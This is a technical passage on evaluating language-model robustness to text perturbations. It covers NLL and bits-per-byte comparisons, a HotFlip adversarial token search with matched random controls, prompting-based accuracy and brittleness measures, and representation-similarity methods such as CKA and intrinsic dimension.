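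Chan and colleagues' table almost certainly gives the NLL of the corrupted text itself, although they describe NLL as the probability of "the observed continuation", which sounds like the score of an untouched text. Their formula conditions each token only on earlier tokens of the same sequence, and their adversarial search swaps tokens in a sequence to raise that sequence's own NLL. An earlier post by the corresponding author, *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently* (emilyzfliu, 2026), gives the same formula for the input text. The size of the numbers also supports this reading, since a predictor that used only the overall frequency of each token would score well below 10.238 on intact English.

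### How much of the rise is fragility

No model can predict a token that a program has drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so even the best possible prediction of a random one costs $\ln 50{,}257 = 10.82$ nats. Now imagine a predictor built with full knowledge of the corruption process, which predicts the intact tokens as well as GPT-2 does on clean text. If the program replaces a share $p$ of the tokens, this predictor scores about

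$$p \ln V + (1-p)\,\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{clean}} + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The last term is the cost of not knowing in advance which tokens are random. At 30% the sum is $0.3 \times 10.82 + 0.7 \times 3.917 + 0.61 = 6.60$.

At a rate of 30%, GPT-2's NLL rose by 4.65 nats, from 3.917 to 8.569. The imaginary predictor's NLL rises by 2.68 nats, so 58% of GPT-2's increase need not reflect fragility. That share is 61% at a rate of 5% and 66% at 50%. Not all of the remaining 1.97 nats at 30% reflects fragility either, because random tokens destroy information about their neighbours and GPT-2 was given no indication that three tokens in ten would be noise.

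For edits that keep every token in its place, averaging the loss separately over edited and intact positions shows how much the edits affect the intact text. Readers cannot recover these two averages from the published mean. For GPT-2, that mean is consistent with an average loss of 12 nats on the random tokens and 7.1 on the intact ones, or with 15 and 5.8. The edits would have raised the loss on the intact tokens by 3.2 nats in the first case and 1.9 in the second, and only scores for individual tokens can show which estimate is closer.

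Under character noise, by contrast, NLL *falls* from 7.213 to 6.732 as the rate rises from 30% to 50%. Output divergence keeps rising, from 0.883 to 0.932, so GPT-2 is not recovering at the higher rate. emilyzfliu attributes the irregular curve to changed token boundaries, and a rough calculation supports this. Heavy noise breaks words into short fragments, many of them single characters. The replacements come from letters, digits and common punctuation, perhaps 70 symbols, and predicting a random choice among 70 gives an NLL of only $\ln 70 \approx 4.2$ nats. As a text approaches pure noise, it contains more tokens, and each becomes easier to predict than a random choice from the full vocabulary. The standard deviation across texts also halves, from 0.383 on clean text to 0.193 at 50%, which is consistent with all the passages turning into the same kind of noise.

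Changing how text is split into tokens can raise the NLL even when the letters stay the same. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that small models pre-trained with randomly varied splits predicted text with the standard splits slightly worse than an ordinarily trained model, but handled unusual splits better. Here too, the score includes the unusual tokens themselves, to which a model trained only on standard splits can be expected to assign low probability.

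### Comparing models with different tokenizers

On clean text, GPT-2's average NLL across its four sizes was 0.592 higher than the average of the two Qwen2.5 models. With 5% random tokens, the gap shrank to 0.438, so GPT-2's NLL rose by 0.154 less than Qwen2.5's. Claims about robustness need this baseline adjustment, which subtracts each model's clean score from its perturbed score, because the raw gap mostly reflects how well each family predicts clean text.

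The adjusted figures seem to show that GPT-2 withstands random tokens better, and increasingly so at higher rates. Much of this comes from the vocabulary. Chan and colleagues drew the random tokens from each model's own vocabulary, and Qwen2.5's has about 152,000 tokens, so a random one costs at least 11.93 nats instead of 10.82. Qwen2.5 also starts from a lower clean NLL, so it has more to lose whenever noise replaces a predictable token. Applying the formula for the imaginary predictor to both families gives the difference one would expect if neither had any fragility:

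| Random tokens | GPT-2's rise minus Qwen2.5's | Difference expected without fragility |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.154 | −0.085 |
| 30% | −0.860 | −0.510 |
| 50% | −1.302 | −0.850 |

More than half of GPT-2's apparent advantage disappears. The rest may not be reliable, since Chan and colleagues worked from rounded means and could not compute paired intervals. The direction of the difference also depends on the perturbation. When they shuffled tokens at 30%, GPT-2's NLL rose by 0.299 more than Qwen2.5's.

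Baseline adjustment leaves another difficulty, which is that NLL is an average per token and the two families cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models give a 400-byte passage exactly the same probability, for a total of 320 nats. If one tokenizer makes 100 tokens of it and the other 80, the NLLs are 3.2 and 4.0, although the predictions are equally good. Bits per byte removes this difference by dividing the same total by the length of the text in bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

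$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{\ln 2}$$

Both models now score 1.15. The evaluation program lm-eval reports bits per byte alongside perplexity per word and per byte, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024).

Converting to bits per byte also helps with the unexpected fall in per-token NLL as character noise increases. Suppose a 450-byte passage has 220 tokens after 30% noise and 250 after 50%. These token counts are invented, but the per-token NLLs are GPT-2's. The per-token NLL falls from 7.213 to 6.732, while bits per byte rise from 5.09 to 5.40. If an edit adds or deletes characters, the assessor should divide by the byte count of the *original* text in both runs to keep the denominator fixed.

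*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte is only partly independent of the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Two models whose probabilities match on every text get the same score, whatever their tokenizers. But untrained models, which give every token an equal probability, get different scores depending on their vocabulary size. On English web text, their bits per byte are lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000.

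An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary has an NLL of 10.82 per token on every text, clean or corrupted, so it appears perfectly stable by this measure. If noise raises the number of tokens in a 450-byte passage from 100 to 150, the same model's bits per byte rise from 3.47 to 5.21, entirely because of the tokenizer. Tao and colleagues found that character noise disturbs the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words at the same rate, depending on the tokenizer. Bits per byte therefore measure the tokenizer and the network together. This is usually appropriate because developers adapt the two as a pair, but the score does not indicate which one is responsible for a weakness.

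Bits per byte also share a flaw with NLL. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) points out that one sentence can correspond to many token sequences. The score includes only the probability of the sequence that the tokenizer produces, because summing over all of them is infeasible. The model's true probability for the string is therefore somewhat higher than the score implies.

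To compare model families, the assessor should edit the text once, as a string, and give that same string to every model, because drawing random tokens from each model's own vocabulary gives each family a different test. The fairest score is the change in bits per byte on an unedited continuation, since every model then predicts the same bytes and none of them are random symbols. This score still measures prediction and may be a poor predictor of performance on later tasks. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined one network design trained with 85 different tokenizers and found that bits per byte on a benchmark's own text correlated only weakly with the benchmark score. The strongest correlation among four benchmarks was −0.30.

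### Searching for the most harmful tokens

Searching for damaging tokens can get closer to the worst case than making random edits. One way to search is with HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed for text classifiers. It computes the gradient of the loss, which indicates how the loss would respond to a small change in the input, and uses it to estimate the effects of all possible replacements at once. Testing each replacement directly would take a separate pass through the model.

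The original method needs a label for each text, because its loss is the error of a classifier. Chan and colleagues replaced that loss with the NLL of the text, which serves as its own answer key, so the search works on a base model. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a share $p$ of the positions at random.
2. At a chosen position $i$, compute the gradient of the NLL with respect to the token's embedding $e_{x_i}$, the vector that represents the token at the model's input.
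3. For every token $t$ in the vocabulary, estimate the rise in NLL as $(e_t - e_{x_i})^\top \nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathrm{NLL}$, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Run the model with each of the 50, and keep the one with the highest actual NLL, provided that it beats the original token.
5. Go on to the next position with this change in place.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. For a text of 128 tokens at 30%, the search visits 38 positions and tests 1,900 replacements. Testing the whole vocabulary at those positions would require about 1.9 million tests.

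Any foreign token is hard to predict, so a high NLL after this attack would prove little by itself. Chan and colleagues therefore made a matched random control, a second copy of the text with a uniformly random token at each position where the search accepted a replacement. Because both copies are edited in the same positions, a difference in NLL must come from the choice of tokens.

| Model | HotFlip, 5% | Control, 5% | Gap | HotFlip, 30% | Control, 30% | Gap |
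|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 0.57 | 11.03 | 8.52 | 2.51 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 0.53 | 9.87 | 8.41 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 0.65 | 10.68 | 8.35 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 0.60 | 10.34 | 8.29 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 0.59 | 10.09 | 8.87 | 1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 0.56 | 9.80 | 8.61 | 1.19 |

HotFlip did more damage than its control on every model at both rates, and it also changed GPT-2's internal representations more. On the smallest GPT-2 at the 30% rate, random tokens account for about 65% of the attack's rise in loss over clean text, and HotFlip's choice of tokens accounts for the other 35%. The attack raised the average loss to 11.03, slightly above the 10.82 that GPT-2 would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

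The search does not require replacements to preserve meaning, so the gap does not show that GPT-2 fails on text that still means the same. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to a word-level sentiment classifier and required replacements to be similar words of the same part of speech, they could create only 41 successful examples, about 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right. Part of the gap also comes from the replacements themselves being improbable, rather than from worse predictions of the intact tokens. The gradient in step 2 reflects harm to later predictions, but step 4 also favors replacements that are themselves improbable. Scoring only the unedited positions, in both the attacked text and the control, would remove that part.

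The smaller gaps of the Qwen2.5 models at 30% could reflect a weaker search as easily as robustness, since 50 candidates cover 0.1% of GPT-2's vocabulary but only 0.03% of Qwen2.5's. The number of candidates matters a good deal. With one candidate per position, the attack brought GPT-2's NLL to 8.91, barely above the random control's 8.52, and an assessor who stopped there might have reported that chosen tokens were hardly worse than random ones. With 100 candidates, the NLL reached 11.65 and was still rising slowly. The positions were random, so a search that also chose where to edit could do more damage.

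A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found this when they trained a news classifier on adversarial examples from a quick version of HotFlip. The full search still succeeded on 69% of texts, down from 98% before this training. An assessor can at least enlarge the shortlist until the NLL levels off, repeat the search with other positions, and report the search size with the result.

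## Testing answers by prompting, with the weights unchanged

A rise in NLL shows that a perturbation has made a text harder to predict, but not whether the model would still answer a question correctly. A base model can answer questions with its weights unchanged if the assessor writes a prompt whose most probable continuation should be the correct answer. The assessor can then perturb the question and check whether the answer changes.

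### Getting an answer from a base model

The simplest prompt is a cloze query, a sentence with a blank. BERT can fill a blank anywhere in the sentence, but a model that predicts from left to right can fill one only at the end, as in "The capital of France is ...". The model's answer is the most probable word, chosen from either its whole vocabulary or a fixed list of candidates.

For a multiple-choice question, the program appends each option to the question, computes the option's probability and picks the most probable one. *perturber* scored its science questions this way. Long options tend to score lower because every extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below 1. Dividing the log probability by the option's length reduces this bias but can change which option is picked, so the same rule has to apply to clean and perturbed questions.

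A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question. For film reviews, each example might consist of "Review:", the text of a review, "Label:" and either "favourable" or "unfavourable". The prompt ends with a new review and "Label:", so the natural continuation is one of those two words.

Including examples in the prompt can greatly affect a base model's score. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models on sorting requests such as "Set an alarm for 7am" into categories. Pythia-6.9B, a base model, averaged 13.0% on eight datasets whose prompts listed the categories but gave no examples. On a ninth dataset, with five examples in the prompt, it scored 83.8%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because always answering "flight", the most common label in the ninth dataset, would have scored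 74.6%. The smaller Pythia-2.8B scored only slightly more than that, at 76.0%. Assessors should therefore always report this baseline.

### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose an assessor asks five multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in two paraphrases. The table lists three imaginary models' answers to each question, with the answer to the original wording first.

| Question | Correct | Model A | Model B | Model C |
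|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, A, A | A, A, A | A, A, A |
| 2 | C | C, C, B | C, C, C | C, C, C |
| 3 | B | B, D, B | D, D, D | B, B, B |
| 4 | D | A, D, A | B, B, B | D, D, D |
| 5 | A | C, C, A | C, C, C | A, B, B |

The mean accuracy drop is the accuracy on the originals minus the average accuracy on the paraphrases. Agreement is the share of pairs of versions of the same question that get the same answer, right or wrong. Worst-case accuracy is robust accuracy over a fixed list of versions:

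$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 if not.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the originals | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Mean accuracy drop | 0 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| Agreement | 47% | 100% | 87% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 20% | 40% | 80% |

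Model C looks the least robust by mean drop, although most people would choose it. Model A's drop is zero only because its new errors and its accidental repairs cancel out. Agreement ranks model B first because it repeats the same three wrong answers. Worst-case accuracy gives the most sensible order here, but it combines competence and stability in one number, so a reader also needs the accuracy on the originals. Adding versions can lower this score but never raise it, so a score over three versions is not comparable with one over twenty.

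### Early tests on base models

Researchers first used these methods on small masked models such as BERT. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020) tested two changes to cloze queries. The first inserted a negation, which should have changed the answer, but the models often gave the same one, so "Birds cannot ..." could still produce "fly". The second put a misleading word in front of an intact query. This should not have changed the answer, but "Talk? Birds can ..." could produce "talk".

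A year later, Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a collection of 328 phrasings for 38 kinds of fact. For example, the phrasings for a series' original channel include "originally aired on" and "premiered on". Their consistency score is the agreement measure above, and BERT's answers matched for only about 60% of the pairs. A baseline that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact scores 100%, like model B.

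*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) extended such testing in 2022 to larger models, both base and instruction-tuned, with five examples in each prompt. Its robustness metric is worst-case accuracy over edits such as typos, extra spaces and changed capitalization. If the original question counts as one of the versions, this score cannot exceed accuracy on the unedited questions, so part of any correlation between the two comes from the definition. This matters for a later dispute about whether competent models are robust.

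### Separating brittleness from difficulty

A model may fail a question because the question is hard or because of the way somebody phrased it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues separate these causes by splitting the variance of the results. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, over all questions $D$ and all versions $P$ of each question. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{brittleness}}$$

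The first term is large when the model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the sum of the two.

Model A in the example has a total variance of 0.24, of which 0.18 is within questions, for a brittleness score of 74%. Model B scores 0% and model C 38%. The score can mislead when a model is very accurate, because such a model has little total variance. A model with one wrong answer among the 15 would score 71%, almost as much as model A, even though its within-question variance is only 0.04. Within-question variance is therefore a safer basis for comparison than the score.

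Romanou and colleagues found that brittleness accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They treat these shares as upper bounds because they ran each version once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. A harsher set of edits would also raise every share, so shares are comparable only when they come from the same set of edits.

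On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level edit lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 percentage points, while the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered the open-weight models' scores by at most 1.2 points. Part of this difference comes from how the edits were made. The typo program gave each word a 50% chance of an error, while GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer.

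These results most likely describe adapted models, so they are not direct evidence about base models. Romanou and colleagues name the Llama and Qwen families without specifying base or instruction-tuned versions. But Meta released Llama 3.3 only in instruction-tuned form, and every model received an instruction to put its answer letter inside a tag.

### The same text in different tokens

Retokenization changes how a prompt is split into tokens without changing its text. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, applied it to OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, from early pre-training checkpoints to the final instruction-tuned model. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems in which the model completes a function and a program runs tests on it. This format suits a base model because the prompt is the beginning of a code file.

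For each problem, Jain and colleagues made 30 random segmentations at each of five rates, added the standard one, and let the model write its most probable program for each. They report the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen segmentations leads to a correct program. With $n$ segmentations, of which $c$ succeed, this is

$$\text{pass@retok}(k) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

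If two of ten segmentations succeed, the score is 20% for $k = 1$ and 78% for $k = 5$, while worst-case accuracy is zero. The metric suits a search for correct programs, one of the uses Jain and colleagues have in mind. The value at $k = 1$ is the relevant one for robustness.

The failure rate on re-segmented prompts fell before training step 100,000 and then, more sharply, at supervised fine-tuning. The failure rate on standard prompts fell at the same two stages. Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness to segmentation follows general competence and is not a separate skill. The remaining gap between the two rates is harder to interpret because it mixes the effects of segmentation and sampling method. The model sampled its programs at random on standard prompts but always took the most probable token on re-segmented prompts.

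A base model that fails this task can still get information from unusual tokens. Jain and colleagues also gave models a re-segmented copy of a Wikipedia passage, followed by the same passage in standard tokens. For the instruction-tuned OLMo 2, the copy reduced the loss on the standard passage from about 2.5 nats per token to 0.06. Base checkpoints also learned to use the copy, and their loss with it kept falling during pre-training after their loss without it had levelled off. *Broken Tokens?* similarly concludes that the base models that could not continue such text fluently still picked up its meaning. A test that requires a base model to write an answer would not detect this.

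Another way to study segmentation is to change the tokenizer before training. Comparing models from different developers can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the models also differ in data, size and training. *TokSuite* (2025) avoids this problem with a set of base models that share everything except the tokenizer. Its test questions cover general knowledge, arithmetic and science in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, with perturbations that occur in ordinary writing.

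*TokSuite* includes only questions that more than 70% of its models answered correctly in the clean version. This leaves room for accuracy to fall but introduces a bias. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, and the models would not repeat all of them on a new wording, so average accuracy would probably fall a little even under a harmless edit. The bias affects the size of a drop more than the comparison between tokenizers, since all the models face the same questions. Adding a paraphrase that should be easy for every tokenizer would show how much of the drop comes from the selection.

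### Does competence bring robustness?

An assessor could skip most of these tests if accurate models were always robust, and Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) come close to recommending this in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They ran nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, which ranged from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each example was run in 24 configurations that varied the wording, the examples in the prompt, the sampling temperature and irrelevant characters. They counted an example as robust only if all 24 answers agreed. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness measured this way. The models they name, such as gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout Instruct, are adapted ones.

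Ganesh and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their intent classification study that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typos. They tested 15 base models, 23 instruction-tuned models and 3 reasoning models on 500 requests to voice assistants, with and without typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost 11.7% under typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost only 1.3%.

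These losses are probably percentages of the answers that were correct before the typos, not percentage points as Ganesh and colleagues describe them. With 500 requests, a loss in percentage points must be a multiple of 0.2, and neither 1.3 nor 11.7 is. Qwen2-7B-Instruct would then have lost 42 of 359 correct answers (11.7%), or 8.4 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would have lost 4 of 312 (1.3%), or 0.8 points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct would still have lost much more accuracy.

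Most of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. The 92.4% comes mainly from differences between *datasets*, because models are accurate and consistent on film reviews and neither on graduate-level science. Ganesh and colleagues compare different *models* on a single dataset. Both findings can be true, and the data from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that they are. On film reviews, all nine models were between 95% and 97% accurate, but their consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy and by 22 points in consistency. The retokenization study found the same pattern. Accuracy and robustness rose together as OLMo 2 trained, but across model families the gap between standard and re-segmented prompts varied, and was smallest for Qwen3-8B.

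Other design differences contribute. The 24 configurations are mild, while typos damage the words that identify a request. Ganesh and colleagues used one random set of typos and did not report a correlation across models, so their conclusion rests on a few striking pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the best of 28 models in a single run, so its loss would probably be larger with new typos. Ganesh and colleagues also scored any output that did not match a category as wrong, so some of the losses may be formatting failures.

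Ashury-Tahan and colleagues support their case by comparing real models with a baseline in which errors fall at random. Under this baseline, a model with 96% accuracy would get all 24 versions of a question right only 38% of the time ($0.96^{24}$), and real models are far more consistent. But the baseline is weak because a model can beat it if its errors concentrate on a few hard questions, even if it is no more robust than others of similar accuracy.

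For someone assessing a single model, low accuracy on a task is therefore a good warning that its answers are fragile. But accuracy does not show which of two similarly accurate checkpoints is more robust, so it does not support the suggestion by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that researchers can reduce their efforts to measure robustness.

### Failures that come from the prompt

Prompting adapts a model to a particular use, even though the weights stay the same. The test therefore measures the model and the prompt together, and either can cause a failure.

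In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues added five quotation marks before and after each question, and the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, or from 33.1% to 10.7% with solved examples in the prompt. Guessing would score between 20% and 25% on most of these tests, so a score of 10.7% most likely means that many outputs contained no answer in the required tag, which is a different fault from choosing the wrong option. Ganesh and colleagues found a clear case of missing answers, in which a small reasoning model scored zero because its reasoning used up the limit of 20 output tokens before it reached an answer.

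Base models can also fail because pre-training rewards a model for continuing a text in the same style, and the natural continuation of a text full of errors may contain more errors. Romanou and colleagues saw this on HumanEval, where word-level edits reduced the accuracy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken spacing into its programs and wrote lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which can't run even though the logic is intact. A base model may well do this more than an adapted model like this one, because it hasn't been trained to write clean answers to messy questions.

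Several precautions help to separate these failures from a failure to use the question:

- Perturb only the question. Jain and colleagues put typos only in the description of each programming task and left the surrounding code intact. Under these conditions, typos did less damage to the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 than re-segmentation did.
- Score fixed answer options as well as free text. If the correct option keeps the highest probability while the written answer fails, the fault lies in the writing.
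- Count unreadable outputs separately from wrong answers, on clean and perturbed questions alike.
- Run the test with two sets of solved examples, one in which all the questions are clean and one in which they contain typos but have clean answers. If the second set restores the accuracy, the model could use the damaged questions all along and was following their style.
- Repeat the test with several prompt templates and report the range. If a loss appears under only one template, the evidence points to that template more than to the checkpoint.

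## Comparing hidden representations of clean and perturbed text

A prompting test can fail because of the prompt or the answer format. Comparing the model's internal vectors avoids both problems because it requires no prompt or answer. The assessor runs the clean and perturbed text through the frozen model and measures the distance between their representations.

### From two texts to one number

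The assessor can record the vectors at every layer in one pass through the model. The last layer matters most if the later application will use its vectors, and the other layers show where the shift grows or shrinks. *How Perturbations Propagate* leaves out the input embeddings because they differ wherever the tokens differ, regardless of how the model processes them.

A typo often changes the number of tokens, so the vectors of the clean and perturbed texts may not match position by position. Pooling solves this by averaging all the token vectors of a text into one, but a misspelled word that breaks into four tokens then counts four times. In a model that processes text from left to right, every token before the edit keeps the same vector, so a typo near the end of a long text moves the average much less than the same typo near the start.

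The alternative is to match each unedited word in the clean text with the same word in the perturbed text by position, average the vectors of its subword tokens if it has several, and compare the two resulting vectors. This measures how much the edit changes the representations of unedited words.

The usual measures for two vectors $u$ and $v$ are cosine similarity and Euclidean distance:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad d_E(u,v) = \|u - v\|$$

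For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$, the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the Euclidean distance is 1.41. Doubling $v$ raises the distance to 5.39 but doesn't change the cosine similarity, which depends only on direction.

Neither number means much without a reference point. In many models all texts have vectors that point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. Suppose a sentence and its version with a typo have a cosine of 0.97, while unrelated sentences average 0.95. The normalized shift is

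$$\frac{1 - \cos(\text{clean}, \text{perturbed})}{1 - \text{average cosine of unrelated texts}} = \frac{0.03}{0.05} = 60\%$$

The typo moved the vector 60% as far as a complete change of subject, although a cosine similarity of 0.97 looks high. This percentage depends on the distance measure. If the assessor scales the vectors to length 1 and uses Euclidean distance, the same figures give 77%, because the distance is then $\sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$. A report should name the measure and use the same one throughout. The assessor should draw the unrelated pairs from the same test texts and compute their average separately for each model and layer.

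Heydari and colleagues warn that comparing raw cosines from different models can mislead. For example, when they masked 90% of the content words, the mean cosine was about 0.71 for SimCSE, an existing model for sentence vectors, and 0.78 for their own network. Despite this small gap, SimCSE's vectors identified the original among 3,000 sentences only about 16% of the time, compared with 66% for their network.

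### Comparing the whole geometry

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of vectors. Let $A$ be a table with one row per token and one column per dimension, let $\tilde A$ be the same table for the perturbed text, and let the subscript $c$ mean that each column has had its mean subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A, \tilde A) = \frac{\|A_c^\top \tilde A_c\|_F^2}{\|A_c^\top A_c\|_F \; \|\tilde A_c^\top \tilde A_c\|_F}$$

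where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With a single dimension, this is the squared correlation between the clean and perturbed values. With many, it is 1 when the tokens keep the same arrangement relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement has rotated, changed size or moved. If a perturbation adds the same offset to every vector, CKA stays at 1, while the cosines may fall.

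CKA is sensitive to outlier dimensions, whose values vary far more than the rest. For example, suppose a representation has 768 uncorrelated dimensions, one of which has ten times the standard deviation of the others. If a perturbation scrambles the other 767 and leaves that one unchanged, CKA over many tokens is $100^2/(100^2 + 767) = 0.93$, although almost the entire representation has changed. Chan and colleagues cite Davari and colleagues on this weakness, and remove the five dimensions with the highest variance in the clean text before computing CKA. Reporting CKA with and without these dimensions would show how much they affect the score.

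A small sample also inflates CKA. For two tables of independent random numbers with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, the expected score is about $p/(n+p)$. That is 0.86 for one text of 128 tokens and 768 dimensions, but 0.02 for 300 such texts pooled together. The dimensions of real representations are correlated, which changes these values, so the assessor should measure the baseline by computing CKA between unrelated texts.

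### Intrinsic dimension

A representation may have 768 numbers per token while the vectors lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, as points on a crumpled sheet of paper fill only two dimensions of a room. The two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) estimates this intrinsic dimension from distances alone. For each token vector $i$, a program finds the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and takes their ratio $\mu_i = r_2/r_1$. The estimate for $N$ vectors is

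$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

The method works because the number of neighbours within a given radius grows with the $d$-th power of that radius. In a high-dimensional space, the second neighbour is therefore barely farther away than the first. The ratio of their distances, $\mu$, has a median of 2 on a line and only 1.07 in ten dimensions. If the points are spread evenly enough, $\ln \mu$ averages $1/d$, so an average of 0.1 gives an estimated dimension of 10.

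An assessor compares the estimates for clean and perturbed text. An increase or a decrease shows that the local arrangement of the vectors differs, but neither is better.

### What six perturbations did inside GPT-2

Chan and colleagues applied both measures to the smallest GPT-2. CKA generally fell as the edits became heavier. It was lowest for random characters and keyboard typos and stayed comparatively high when they shuffled a window of tokens. At higher edit rates, random characters and typos reduced the intrinsic dimension in the early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other edit.

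The low CKA for characters and typos is hard to interpret. CKA compares two tables of token vectors row by row, and Chan and colleagues made the tables the same size by cutting every text to 128 tokens. A 5% rate of character noise damages about 23% of five-letter words. If each damaged word gains two tokens, the rows are about 23 places out of step after 50 words, so CKA compares the vectors of different words. It would fall even if GPT-2 represented every intact word perfectly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this confound, which also affects synonyms and random words.

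Random replacement and shuffling both keep the token count fixed, but their CKA scores are still not fully comparable. At 30%, shuffling affects a window of 38 tokens. If the window falls at random in a text of 128 tokens, an average of 45 tokens come before it, and their vectors cannot change because GPT-2 reads from left to right. Random replacements are scattered through the text, and the first usually falls within the first few tokens. Part of shuffling's high CKA therefore comes from the position of the changed tokens.

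Changes in intrinsic dimension may also reflect which tokens the text contains. Heavy character noise produces many repeated single-character tokens, whose early vectors probably lie close together, and this lowers the estimate. Random tokens from the whole vocabulary would raise it. This explanation is incomplete, because the early layers of the Qwen2.5 models showed larger increases under the same character noise.

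The comparison of HotFlip with its matched random control is the most reliable internal result because the two differ only in the choice of tokens. At 30%, HotFlip lowered GPT-2's CKA further and raised its intrinsic dimension more than the control did. Across model families, however, the internal and external measures gave conflicting results. Random tokens and random words changed intrinsic dimension more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen2.5 models, but raised NLL less in the GPT-2 models.

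Comparing only aligned, unedited words avoids comparing mismatched rows. To find out how much of the remaining shift comes from segmentation, an assessor can use the retokenization method of Jain and colleagues to create a control, in which the clean text is re-split so that each affected word has as many tokens as its misspelled version. If the control moves the other words' vectors as far as the typos do, the misspelled letters themselves add little to the shift.

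### Testing whether two models tolerate the same changes

Two models can have equally large average shifts and still tolerate different edits. Shared-invariance methods look for edits that leave one model's output or representation unchanged, then test whether the same edits leave the other model's unchanged.

Nanda and colleagues introduced such a measure, STIR, for image models in 2022. A program alters an image until it looks very different but has almost the same representation in the first model, then measures how far the second model's representation moves. The score depends on which model comes first, because one model may tolerate all the changes that the other does and more. In *SALMAN*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the last layer of GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on film reviews, and found a STIR of 0.05 in one direction and 0.75 in the other.

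A program can change pixels gradually but not words, so an unrestricted search on text may produce nonsense. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, therefore allow only one named kind of edit at a time, such as synonyms or swapped letters inside words. For a text $x$ and a reference model $m_1$, a greedy search looks for the edited text that changes the model's output probabilities least:

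$$x^* = \arg\min_{x' \ne x} \|m_1(x) - m_1(x')\|_1$$

The Hard-SCoPE score is the share of these edits that also leave the second model's predicted class unchanged. Soft-SCoPE gives more weight to a text when the edit changes both models' probabilities by similar amounts and in the same direction.

Most of the models in the study had been fine-tuned to classify film reviews. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, was only 3.5 percentage points less accurate than BERT. It tolerated most of the synonyms that BERT tolerated but considerably fewer of the typos, so the two models differed in robustness despite their similar accuracy. Across five sizes of BERT, the larger models tended to tolerate the edits that smaller ones did, but the reverse was less true.

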